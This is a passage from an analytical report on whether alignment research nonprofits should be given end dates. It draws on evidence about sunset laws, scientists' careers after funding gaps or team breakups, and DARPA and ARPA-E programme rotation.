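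### How long agencies last without an end date

A closure rate of 7% or 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how often agencies close without a sunset law. The two best-known studies of American federal agencies report very different rates.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 (85%) of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended.

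Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman and Lewis counted. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945 appears in neither. The organizations on the 1923 list had also already survived until that year, some of them for a very long time. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation and therefore included the ones that closed early. The definition of death matters too, because a merger can count as either survival or closure, as the Texas lottery shows.

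Converting the results to yearly rates gives a rough comparison. Kaufman's organizations died at about 0.3% a year. Lewis's figure implies a rate of at least 1.9% a year if the risk was constant, since none of the agencies was more than about 51 years old. If Texas reviews each agency every 12 years, its record works out to 0.6% a year for outright abolition, or 1.4% including mergers. State and federal agencies differ, and Texas can close an agency between reviews. Still, these rates are not evidence that agencies with sunset dates die unusually fast.

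Lewis found that political turnover was a major cause of agency closures, which became more likely once opponents of an agency's creators took power. A permanent institute with a single funder faces a similar risk when the funder's leadership changes.

### Whether sunset laws improve government

Sunset reviews might make agencies work better even if hardly any close. Early attempts to measure this found little effect. Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, compared spending per head in states with and without sunset laws. States with the laws spent slightly less, but Baugus and Bose quote Waller's warning that the difference was not statistically significant. In the abstract, Waller is more positive and attributes reduced spending to oversight rather than closures. A review for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German policy foundation, also found that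 sunset laws had limited effects.

Russell Sobel and John Dove got a more encouraging result for regulations in a 2012 study of how all 50 states review their rules. According to the John Locke Foundation, another advocacy group, Sobel and Dove found little evidence that it matters who conducts the review, and only weak evidence that the type of review matters. One variable, apparently the presence of a sunset provision, was significant in every model. But states whose voters dislike regulation are probably more likely to adopt sunset provisions in the first place. A state also loses much less by letting a regulation lapse than a funder does by closing a laboratory, because a regulation has no staff or know-how to lose.

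Quandt and Jones studied American states from 1963 to 2022 in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026), the data release for their 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They separated three arrangements that earlier researchers had treated as one: end dates for agencies, end dates for regulations, and resets led by a state's executive branch.

Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in GDP per head in states that adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that had not. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, after adjusting for measured differences. On that assumption, sunset provisions raised GDP per head by $14,000 in 2022 dollars, or 59.8%. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, gives a lower estimate of 27%, about $9,000, within ten years of adoption.

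Neither number is credible as the effect of a sunset law. A gain of 27% over ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, while American income per head has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run. Reviewing licensing boards would have had to more than double the growth rate of most of the country. The Texas commission, which has an incentive to estimate its savings generously, claims about a dollar per Texan per year. The implied gain in GDP is several thousand times larger, and the difference between savings and GDP would not usually explain a gap of that size.

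Much larger policies have had less effect. In *Effects of Kansas' Tax Reform of 2012*, Hayes (2017) found no increase in GDP per head from a reform that left the state's income tax revenue almost 50% below that of a comparable blend of other states.

The most likely explanation is that the growth paths would have differed anyway. Thirty-six states passed their laws within about seven years, and according to Baugus and Bose, only Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota never had one. That leaves few states for comparison, and over the decades being compared, oil prices swung wildly and millions of people moved south. Quandt admits that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" without the states that lack a good match, and that the estimates for some groups of adopting states are negative.

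Quandt and Jones also used synthetic control, the method in the Kansas study. It compares a state with a weighted blend of other states that resembled it before the law changed, and measures how far the two diverge afterwards. The result was robust only for Tennessee, a gain of about $3,000 per head after 1991. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes the results for New Hampshire and Utah as positive but statistically inconclusive, and says Idaho's reset is too recent to judge.

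Tennessee's gain is more plausible, but it comes from a single state, and other unusual things about Tennessee in those years could have contributed, such as the Saturn car factory that General Motors had opened there in 1990. Tennessee stands out because its new regulations expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, so the result is mainly about regulations rather than organizations.

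Quandt's and Jones's employers also have an interest in the answer. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, whose *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) had already urged states to adopt sunset provisions, and Jones works at a company called Vulcan Technologies. Cicero announced the results under the headline "The Evidence Is In". Much of the other research comes from, or reaches the public through, groups that want less regulation, and it measures success by lower spending and fewer rules, which would be a strange way to evaluate an alignment laboratory.

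One of Quandt and Jones's ideas is worth keeping despite their implausible numbers. They think sunset laws work by "cleaning house," with the first reviews removing the obvious waste and later ones finding less because agencies learn how to pass. The Texas savings fit this pattern. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that put Texas's return at $27 per dollar up to 2009, and the commission now reports $17 for the whole period since 1985. If the figures are comparable, which is doubtful because they start in different years, reviews since 2009 have returned only about $9 per dollar.

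### Whether an end date makes agreement easier

Founders sometimes offer an end date in the hope of winning over a doubtful board or funder. Lawmakers have the same hope for sunset clauses, and there is some evidence that the clauses help bills pass. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel, whose work Underhill and Ayres describe, examined 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13% of those with time limits became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause raised the chance of passage by about 60%. But sponsors may negotiate a time limit only when a bill already has a good chance of passing.

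Underhill and Ayres avoided that problem with a randomized experiment. Each of 1,639 American adults read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It was also either permanent, due to expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, or due to expire in five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

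Neither kind of end date changed overall support. Participants didn't find the time-limited laws fairer or their sponsors more sincere. They did think Congress was less likely to keep a failed law if it had a time limit, and that a law with an ordinary five-year limit was more likely to work.

The article's title comes from an unexpected result. Liberals became more willing to support conservative laws when the laws had end dates, but conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal laws with end dates. Underhill and Ayres treat their explanations for this difference as guesses. They hadn't predicted it, their sample was too small for reliable results on each political group, and they didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. The participants were paid online volunteers rather than legislators or philanthropists.

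An end date probably won't help a founder persuade many sceptics. It may reassure people that somebody will deal with failure later, but sunset reviews seldom close anything, so those people have good reason to ask who would deal with it.

### What carries over to a research nonprofit

An end date is credible when people can accept the consequences of the organization closing. If AI companies came to rely on a nonprofit to test their models before release, it would be in the same position as the Texas Medical Board, and its funder would pay for a last-minute rescue. Its staff would therefore not believe the end date in its charter. The same end date would be credible for a team that had published its dataset and handed over the maintenance, because that team could close without anyone outside noticing.

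Whether a sunset takes effect also depends on whether somebody wants the closure. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because its opponents only had to block renewal. By contrast, Congress gave many of the 2017 tax cuts an end date of December 2025, which helped reduce their official cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. It then made most of them permanent in July 2025. An alignment nonprofit is more like the tax cuts, since its staff, board and grant officer will probably all want it to continue. But a funder, unlike a legislature, can promise its money elsewhere in advance, so that renewal would mean taking a grant away from someone else.

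Choosing reviewers is harder for alignment research than in Texas, where the reviewers don't work for the agency or compete with it. Few people can judge alignment research well, and many of them work for AI companies, rival laboratories or the funder. Reviewers also gain power over the organization. Baugus and Bose argue in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that legislatures value sunset review mainly as a bargaining tool, because the threat of refusal gives them influence over an agency's agenda even when they intend to renew it. A funder would gain the same influence over a laboratory. If the funder's interests shift every few years, a laboratory that needs its approval will shift too, which is the mission drift the rule was meant to prevent.

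Fixing the test in the charter would limit that power. Underhill and Ayres point out that under a conditional sunset clause, a good evaluation can either permit renewal, which somebody must still vote for, or trigger it automatically. Automatic renewal leaves the funder less room to bargain and requires a test that outsiders can apply.

Reviews take up a larger share of a small organization's time. Baugus and Bose estimate that reviewing a board and acting on the result takes several hundred to several thousand hours of work. For a laboratory with ten researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, a review that takes 2,000 hours, including the reviewers' time, would equal 11% of a year's work. Spread over a 12-year cycle, that is less than 1% of the laboratory's work, but over three years it is almost 4%. A review as slow as the Texas one would also last for most of a three-year organization's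 life. A small team with three years of funding would do better with a firm end date and no renewal review. A large institute could manage one thorough review after perhaps five years and, if the cleaning-house theory is right, should expect each later review to achieve less.

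## Studies of scientists when funding or teams end

Studies of sunset laws count agencies and contain almost nothing about the people who worked in them. Scientists are easier to follow because grants, patents and tax returns identify them by name. Economists have used these records to study what happens when a laboratory's funding arrives late, when a close collaborator dies and when an employer goes bankrupt. Each of these events takes away something that a planned closure would too, though none is itself a planned closure.

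### Grants that came late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines how a break in funding affects the people who work in a laboratory. It uses delays in grant renewals at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory has to apply for renewal. Sometimes the NIH agrees to renew but the money comes late.

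The study linked university payment records to tax records to identify who had worked on which grant and what those people earned later. It then used difference-in-differences to compare staff in laboratories that waited more than 30 days for renewal with staff in laboratories that waited less. Every laboratory in both groups eventually got its money, so the comparison separates the effect of a funding gap from the effect of losing a grant.

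In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the US afterwards. Tham and colleagues call this a 40% increase. The share not working in the US also rose in laboratories whose funding came promptly, by about 7.5 points if 3 points is 40% of that rise.

Those three mostly did not come back. Using the 2020 census, Tham and colleagues estimate that about half of them left the country permanently, and that this half became 90% less likely to publish, so they had apparently not just taken their research elsewhere. Among people who kept working in the US, those who had been through a gap earned 20% less than those who had not. Graduate students and postdocs suffered most, and faculty were largely unharmed. Laboratories with several grants showed no effect.

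Longer gaps did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that uncertainty about whether the money will come hurts people as much as the missing money does. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Staudt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a conference presentation of the same work with the same results, includes interviews with six laboratory heads. One, the cancer researcher David Cheresh, said that the NIH's uncertainty carried over into hiring decisions. The presentation also reports that the gaps' effect on employment is about a third as large as the effect of motherhood among women with biology doctorates.

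The delays weren't random. Some renewals probably ran late because reviewers had doubts, and a laboratory in decline might have lost people anyway. Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of a decline that had only just begun. However, staff didn't leave the laboratories with several grants, where a late renewal should also have been a bad sign. This is some evidence that decline doesn't explain the departures elsewhere.

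A professor whose grant lapses can keep a postdoc on other money, but the staff of a closing organization have no other money unless a university, a parent institute or the funder provides it.

A much bigger interruption began in 2025. According to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report by the think tank ITIF, the NIH issued 12,588 grants that year, compared with an average of 16,099 over the previous decade, and 24% fewer R01s than expected. It is too early to trace the careers of the people affected, but there is some survey evidence. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026), 43.2% of young astrobiologists said that delays to one set of federal grants had affected their careers, and 89.3% expected delayed or canceled government funding to affect their future careers. Worried people were probably more likely to answer,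 but the second figure still matters for an organization with an end date, because its staff know from their first day that the funding will stop.

### Longer horizons

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and recommended dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third anyway. The method worked within four years and led to a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize, but if it had failed, the grant would have ended.

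Manso's model predicts that scientists would gamble like this more often if failure hurt them less. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined this prediction at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit. HHMI funds people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years at first, and its first review is lenient. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and were hard to renew after a failure.

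Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and relied mainly on the NIH. After dropping people with no reasonable counterpart in the other group, they had 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. By their preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that, adjusted for age, did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

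The HHMI investigators and the prize winners differed from the start, because universities nominate HHMI's candidates and a jury looks for people who have already had a big success on their own. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up, so they gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators in earlier successes, funding and career stage. This reduced the difference between the groups by about a third. Weighting cannot adjust for things that only the jury saw, such as a candidate's plan to try something new. The HHMI investigators' extra flops count against the idea that HHMI merely picked future stars, although Azoulay and colleagues accept that the jury may be good at spotting people who are about to take risks.

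HHMI also gave its investigators a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a long horizon from the effects of money, freedom and good feedback.

For three years after appointment, the HHMI investigators and the comparison group published at about the same rate, and the comparison group may even have been slightly ahead on highly cited papers. The HHMI investigators moved ahead only in the fourth or fifth year. A funder who reviewed this expensive programme after three years would have seen no benefit. An alignment organization that lasts three years might likewise close before its boldest work produced results.

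These results don't support permanence, though, because HHMI appointments often end. HHMI dropped 15.5% of investigators at the end of their first term and 28.3% of the remainder at the end of their second, or about 39% in total. HHMI ended appointments much more often than Texas sunset reviews end agencies, and its investigators still took more risks. Those who lose an appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other money, so they don't have to close their laboratories. They also keep their university jobs. So few scientists in the study left science that Azoulay and colleagues could not use departures as a measure of failure.

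Tenure may affect scientists' willingness to take risks as much as the length of their grants does. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a nationally representative survey that asked academics how a hypothetical grant would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. The effects were small, and respondents would give up very little money to get more time. Answers about a hypothetical grant are weaker evidence than behavior under a real one. But most staff of a time-limited organization have no tenure to return to, so seven guaranteed years may encourage less risk-taking than HHMI's results suggest. Hiring tenured professors on leave from their universities would avoid this problem, at least for senior posts.

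### The value of a close collaborator

Closure also separates people who have learned to work together. The harm from this is hard to measure because teams usually split up for a reason, such as a quarrel or a better offer. Death is closer to chance, so Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records to follow the surviving co-inventors of 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each inventor who died with a living one of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and followed that person's co-inventors too.

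Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about 4% less than they otherwise would have, or $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower. The gap opened gradually, partly because inventions already under way were still being completed in the first few years.

Colleagues who had never invented anything with the dead person did slightly better afterwards, if anything, so grief or disruption at the firm probably doesn't explain the losses. The survivors who lost most had worked with the dead person a great deal, and most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have made together. Jaravel and colleagues then tested whether partnerships are valuable because two people suit each other or because they learn to work together. The evidence favored learning, which predicts that the value grows with each project rather than being there from the beginning.

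The longer a team has worked together, the more its members lose when they separate. But the value of working together belongs to the people rather than their employer. Jaravel and colleagues found a similar loss when one inventor worked at a university and the other at a company. They also found that teams often outlast a job. They took teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and looked at the members' other patents from 1997 to 2007. Of the patents owned by a different organization, 21.6% included another member of the 2002 team.

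*Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) examined the deaths of eminent life scientists and found a significant fall in high-quality output only among collaborators whose publications and citations resembled those of the scientist who died. A laboratory whose members all pursue one agenda would therefore have more to lose from splitting up than a loose collection of projects would.

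The other study is harder to reconcile with the American results. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. People who lost a collaborator at a different organization became much less productive, but those who lost one at their own organization were hardly affected. The 2022 version of the study also found that the second group was more likely to win promotion and less likely to leave. The researchers think that employers who need to fill a gap give the remaining team members more resources, and in the 2026 version they credit employers' hiring and knowledge management. Jaravel and colleagues found a loss of about the usual size among American survivors who stayed with the same employer. Nobody has settled why the two countries differ.

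If the German result is right, it counts against closing organizations. A good employer can make up for the loss of one person by hiring, promoting and sharing notes, but a closure removes both the collaborators and the employer who would have replaced them. Former colleagues can still contact each other after a closure, a large advantage that the people in these studies lacked.

### When the employer fails

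Of these events, bankruptcy is the most like a closure, because it can break up a whole workplace at once. Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors between 1980 and 2015 whose employers filed for bankruptcy. They compared inventors going through a bankruptcy with those whose employers went bankrupt at some other time. Inventors were on average 3% to 4% less productive in the ten years after the filing than in the ten years before, and the fall was steepest in the first three years.

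Inventors who had worked in teams did worse after their firm went bankrupt. Patent output fell 6% more, and citations per patent 10% more, for an inventor who had shared every patent with colleagues at the firm than for one who had shared none. Two years later, inventors who only patented in teams were also 12 percentage points less likely to be active. They had been more productive before the bankruptcy, so the difference is unlikely to reflect poor ability.

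Bankrupt firms are not a random sample, and bad research might have bankrupted them. Baghai and colleagues repeated the analysis for firms whose main business was not research, and again for the most prolific tenth of inventors, and found similar results. Patents are an imperfect record of a career, however, because someone who stopped patenting may have become a manager or moved to work that isn't patented. Similarly, an alignment researcher who joins an AI company may disappear from the public record while doing more alignment research than before.

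Inventors' losses depended heavily on what happened next. Those who had worked in teams often ended up at the same place as their old teammates, especially if they had made something valuable together, and moving jointly reduced their losses. Contracts that stopped people from joining competitors made joint moves rarer and losses larger, so an organization that plans to close should leave such clauses out. Team inventors also did better if another industrial firm bought their employer, and worst if their employer was liquidated. However, Ornaghi and Cassi found that more inventors left innovation altogether after acquisitions of pharmaceutical companies. A merger is probably better than liquidation but worse than carrying on.

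In the earlier worked example, with 10% drift a year, a permanent institute came out ahead only if a successor would start about 16% below the old organization. The average loss after a bankruptcy is much smaller, and it reaches only about 10% even with the 6% penalty for people who worked entirely in teams. The comparison is loose because a successor that hires new people also loses know-how that patent counts don't measure.

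### Where alignment researchers would go

A closing date known years ahead gives people time to look for work, arrange to move together and finish their papers. Of the scientists above, only the HHMI investigators, with their two extra years, had that much warning, and they rarely left science. The NIH delays and the bankruptcies are therefore a pessimistic guide to a planned closure. But warning also lets people leave early. The teams in bankrupt firms broke up mostly in the year of the filing and the year after, whereas a team with a published end date could start breaking up a year or two before it, and the people with the best offers would probably leave first.

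In 2026 experienced alignment researchers have good job offers. Under its current hiring plans, Resolution alone could hire the staff of several small laboratories, and funders' budgets are growing fast. If a respected alignment group closed this winter, most of its senior researchers could probably find another alignment job within a few months. This judgement is based on budgets and hiring plans, which are much weaker evidence than the tax records used in the NIH study, because those records show where people went.

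When an organization closes, its alignment researchers may leave the field because other work pays better, whereas a biologist whose grant lapses may leave research because nobody is hiring. The skills that make a person useful for alignment, such as training and testing large models, are just as useful for building more capable ones. Those who stay in alignment may end up inside AI companies, which leaves fewer people free to criticize those companies from outside. Moving as a group is also harder when each member has a different attractive offer, and the studies of inventors suggest that much of the value lies in the group.

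Junior staff face more risk than senior staff when an organization closes. The NIH delays hurt graduate students and postdocs most and had little effect on faculty. A research assistant with one unpublished project has little to show the next employer, and a foreign employee may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. An organization that hires mostly recent graduates therefore needs a better plan for its last year than one that hires people with established reputations.

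Today's job market is also the wrong guide to what staff would face when an organization expires. One founded now with a five-year life would release its staff near the end of 2031. If AI systems do most alignment research by then, there may be few jobs for junior humans, or a desperate shortage of people who can check the systems' work. Funding could also disappear across the field at once. A crash in the value of AI companies could close many alignment organizations in the same year, and a closing date set in 2026 might fall during that crash. Baghai and colleagues point out that teams struggle to move together when the whole industry is in trouble, because few firms can afford to hire a group.

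Founders can guard against some of this. Even short gaps in funding did lasting damage, so people need either a new job before their pay ends or enough money to last until they find one. Six months' pay for everyone at the end of a five-year organization would add 10% to its salary bill. Staff can rely on that promise most if the funder sets the money aside at the start, while it still has it. Paying part of the money only to people who stay until the closing date would also give the best researchers a reason not to leave early. Funding a whole team's next project would do more to keep its members together than paying each of them separately.

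## Programmes and staff terms that end: the record of DARPA and ARPA-E

Few of the scientists in those studies knew in advance when their funding or team would end. Programme managers at the US defence agency DARPA wear ID badges that show when their jobs end. Both the programmes and the managers' jobs last only a few years, though the agency has existed since 1958. DARPA therefore shows what end dates can do inside an institution that has no end date itself.

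### How a programme begins and ends

DARPA has no laboratory. Its programme managers choose problems and pay companies and universities to work on them. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* reports that around 2010, little more than a hundred people were spending about $3 billion a year this way. Managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's recruitment page, *Program Managers*.

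In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a DARPA programme manager from 2017 to 2023, describes how managers get programmes started. Candidates pitch a programme at their interview, although most end up running a different one. Once hired, they have to persuade the agency's leaders to fund an idea. They prepare by answering a list of questions from the 1970s, including what they are trying to do (without jargon), who cares, and how they will check for success.

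If the leaders agree, the manager invites proposals, picks teams for each part of the work and supervises them closely. One of Elliott's programmes aimed to build AI that could coach small human teams, with separate groups to build the AI, study the psychology and run the tests. Meetings took place every six months, sometimes with up to 200 people.

Programmes usually run for three to five years. The manager sets milestones in advance, and a team that misses them can lose its funding. In a programme on optical computer chips that Fuchs describes, teams had to demonstrate working devices within nine months to enter a two-year second phase, with measurable targets every six months. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) describes a programme that ended early. The ALASA programme tried to launch small satellites cheaply from an aircraft, but tests showed that its fuel was dangerously volatile,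 and commercial companies were already making launches cheaper. DARPA stopped developing the launch vehicle at the end of 2015.

When a programme succeeds, DARPA tries to hand its results to the armed forces or a company, a step known as transition.

### One programme from start to transition

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a DARPA-funded study by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, includes the history of a military radio called SPEAKeasy. Older radios needed different hardware for different signals, but SPEAKeasy handled the signals in software, so one radio could do the work of several. The Air Force's Rome Laboratory funded the project first. In 1991 a defence department fund gave it much more money and put DARPA in charge. When that fund ended in 1993, DARPA set up a five-year programme to continue the work.

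The radio's modem did better than expected in a military exercise in April 1996. Six months later, a new DARPA director decided the agency should leave the field and took back the programme's last 30 months of funding.

The programme manager then had to quickly find another organization to take on SPEAKeasy. The Army had not budgeted for it, and the Air Force wanted a finished product. Rome Laboratory eventually agreed to continue the work on a small budget. At a retirement ceremony, the manager happened to mention the radio to an official from the Secretary of Defense's office, who set up a working group. By late 1997 the department had told all the services to adopt a common radio system based largely on SPEAKeasy. The Navy, which had contributed no money, was the first to use the technology.

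The Potomac Institute counts this as a successful transition. But the work outlived its programme only because a permanent laboratory kept it going and the manager happened to attend a particular retirement ceremony. Nor does a transition show that the technology was worth adopting. The common radio system later ran years late and far over budget, and the Pentagon cancelled its main vehicle radio in 2011.

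### The argument for forgetting

DARPA is less concerned than most organizations about losing what experienced staff know, and more concerned that some of it is wrong or out of date. In *Innovation at DARPA*, the agency argues that long-serving employees sometimes cite an old failure as proof that something can't work, when new tools may have made it feasible. People who have never heard of the failure are more willing to try again. March's model of turnover gives this some support, because in it newcomers correct mistakes that everyone else shares.

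DARPA's example is stealth aircraft, which became practical in the 1970s thanks to new radar-absorbing materials and computers that could keep oddly shaped planes in the air. This shows that an idea once judged unworkable can become workable, but not that forgetting the earlier judgment helps. The first stealth fighter in fact benefited from long institutional memory. Lockheed built it at its Skunk Works, a permanent design group whose engineers had spent years trying to hide spy planes from radar. DARPA did not invite Lockheed to compete at first, and the company got in only after the CIA let it share results from that secret work.

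The harm seems to come from remembering that an idea failed without remembering why. An alignment team that records only that a method didn't work may discourage its successors from ever trying it again. Its successors will know when to retry the method if the team also records why it failed, for example because the models of the time were too weak to follow the instructions.

An organization can sometimes change course without people leaving. Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods of extracting cause and effect from text, then replaced most of that system with a large language model when such models arrived. Rotation also doesn't remove everything that should go. Elliott complains that DARPA's rules pile up like "scar tissue" and that it can take decades for somebody to remove them.

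Uncertainty in hiring is a better reason for DARPA's fixed terms. Stefanie Tompkins, then one of its office directors, estimated that 30% of new hires are "amazing" and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. A fixed term lets the agency part with the other 70% without dismissing anyone. It also meets one of Manso's conditions for encouraging risk, because the manager's job ends on the same date whether or not the programme works. DARPA flew a hypersonic glider in 2010 and again in 2011, and both flights failed about nine minutes into a planned 30-minute mission, but the agency named the glider programme's manager Program Manager of the Year.

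### What rotation costs

The Potomac Institute found that a technology typically takes five to twenty years to go from its start at DARPA to military use. Almost every manager leaves before then, and many leave before the programme itself ends. According to a 1999 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, a new manager may need a year to establish a set of programmes. A manager with a four-year term who starts a four-year programme after that first year will leave at least a year before it ends.

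A manager who inherits a programme may not care about it. Companies in the Technology Reinvestment Project, a DARPA scheme that shared research costs with industry, often complained to the Potomac Institute that "the new guy was more interested in his start-up program" than in finishing theirs. DARPA presents this as an advantage, since new managers have no loyalty to old ideas and feel free to cut them. Both descriptions are probably accurate. A manager with no stake in a programme will find it easier to end both bad and good work, and nobody has counted how often each happens.

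Even finished work may come too early for anyone to use. One DARPA programme cut the price of a diamond material for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The armed forces declined it because they would have had to re-engineer existing systems, and overheating wasn't a critical problem for them. The Potomac Institute expected them to need the material eventually, but by then American companies had lost the market. DARPA had no way to keep promoting a result after its programme closed. Gio Wiederhold, a former manager, pointed out that the agency expected some results to go unused until somebody needed them, but never set up a way to keep them available.

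Rotation has not kept DARPA's purpose steady, either. By Fuchs's account, the agency favored basic research in the early 1960s, military needs during the Vietnam War and competition with Japanese industry in the 1980s. Tony Tether, the director from 2001, turned it back towards the military, and the universities' share of its funding fell by almost half. Directors, presidents and Congress made these changes openly, so they don't count as mission drift, but Tether's change would still have disrupted the work of a computer scientist who in 1999 had planned ten years of research around DARPA's interests.

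### Who remembers

Much of DARPA's institutional memory is held outside the agency. Support contractors help managers run their programmes and often stay when the managers leave. The companies and universities that did the research keep their staff and equipment, and the researchers keep in touch. Dan Patt, a programme manager, told the agency that although the project ends, "the community has lasting value."

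The best evidence on how managers build these communities comes from Fuchs, who interviewed about 50 managers, academics and industry researchers between 2006 and 2008. The interviews covered the development of four computer chip technologies that one DARPA office had funded. In the 1990s, one manager noticed that a university researcher had two measurements suggesting a useful property of silicon-germanium. The manager asked for a third measurement, paid for a little more work, and called a scientist at IBM who turned out to be looking at the same thing. IBM got about $2 million. DARPA required the people it funded to present their results to one another at workshops, so leading researchers who had never published together learned what the others were doing. IBM eventually invested its own money, so DARPA could stop funding the work.

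Under Tether, the money went more often to teams led by large companies, but Fuchs found that managers still worked in much the same way. They looked for ideas that several groups shared, funded competing approaches, brought the groups together and tried not to become their permanent sponsor. These habits had survived many changes of staff, even though no one had written them into the rules. But Fuchs chose technologies that had already reached production or that industry considered promising, so the interviews can't show how often the same habits failed.

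DARPA's written records are much worse. When the Potomac Institute searched hard for the results of programmes that began in 1991, it found that its earlier list of successes from the 1990s contained only half of them. An outside community can preserve the skills even if the agency keeps poor records of what it funded.

### How often the results were used

The Potomac Institute documented 124 unclassified products that had reached the armed forces in DARPA's first 40 years, about three a year. It rated six of them "disruptive", including stealth and the internet, but none from the 1990s. A list of successes can't give a success rate, so the institute also identified 18 programmes that began in or around 1991, followed them all, and found that 12 (67%) had transitioned.

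This is the best figure available for a complete group of DARPA programmes, but it is weak. With only 18 programmes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. The institute may also have missed some programmes, and it counted a product as transitioned if a major development project had adopted it, even if no soldier ever used it. Eight of the twelve successes got the lowest impact rating, which meant only that they had transitioned. Half of the 18 programmes were unusually likely to succeed because DARPA had designed them to get a technology into existing equipment or had shared the work with industry. Of the other nine, 56% transitioned.

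The institute compared its result with a study of industry that suggested 18% to 25% for projects at a similar stage. The result looks less favourable beside that of defence programmes set up specifically to move technology into use. Those programmes reported an average transition rate of over 70%, according to an earlier review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. However, DARPA is supposed to take risks that often fail.

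GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined the 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO declined to give a transition rate because DARPA defined and recorded its outcomes too inconsistently. The review also left out abandoned programmes, so even a reliable rate would have overstated how often DARPA's programmes transitioned.

GAO then studied a random sample of ten programmes. The factors that mattered most for transition were military or commercial demand and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were usually visible at the start. Ten cases can't prove much, but the second factor suggests that DARPA's short programmes work best as part of a much longer effort, which is a problem for anyone who credits its success to those programmes being short.

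Buyers often want more mature technology than research agencies will pay to develop, as Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported from the same review. GAO recommended regular checks on transition plans, more training for managers and wider publication of technical data. The defence department declined, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. There appears to be no newer independent evaluation of DARPA's transitions.

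### ARPA-E and the decision to stop

ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, received its first funding in 2009. Its managers can quickly end a project that fails to make progress, according to Physics Today. The Department of Energy (2025) still describes strict milestones as a way to move money rapidly to the most promising technologies.

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff used this power. Staff could abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. They made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications, than uncut projects of a similar final size.

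Staff may have correctly picked the weaker projects. But a cut can also cause the poor result that seems to justify it, because a team that suddenly loses six months may drop the paper it was about to write. We also can't tell from the data what the abandoned projects would have achieved. NIH reviewers wanted to drop Mario Capecchi's gene-targeting project, and until it worked, cutting it would have looked sensible.

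ARPA-E is willing to start unusual projects as well as to stop projects. In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney found that its managers tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about, without a significant loss in short-term performance. A funder can take more risk in choosing projects if it can stop them after a year.

Newer figures measure ARPA-E's size better than its effect. The agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each, and these have led to at least 173 companies, according to a National Academies review described in E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. The companies have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. AAU (2026), an association of universities that receive some of ARPA-E's money, presents this as more than tripling the agency's investment, but some of the companies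 would have found investors anyway. The research on ARPA-E also comes from a small group of people. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) disclose in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that all four of them, including Goldstein and Kearney, worked on an earlier National Academies review of the agency.

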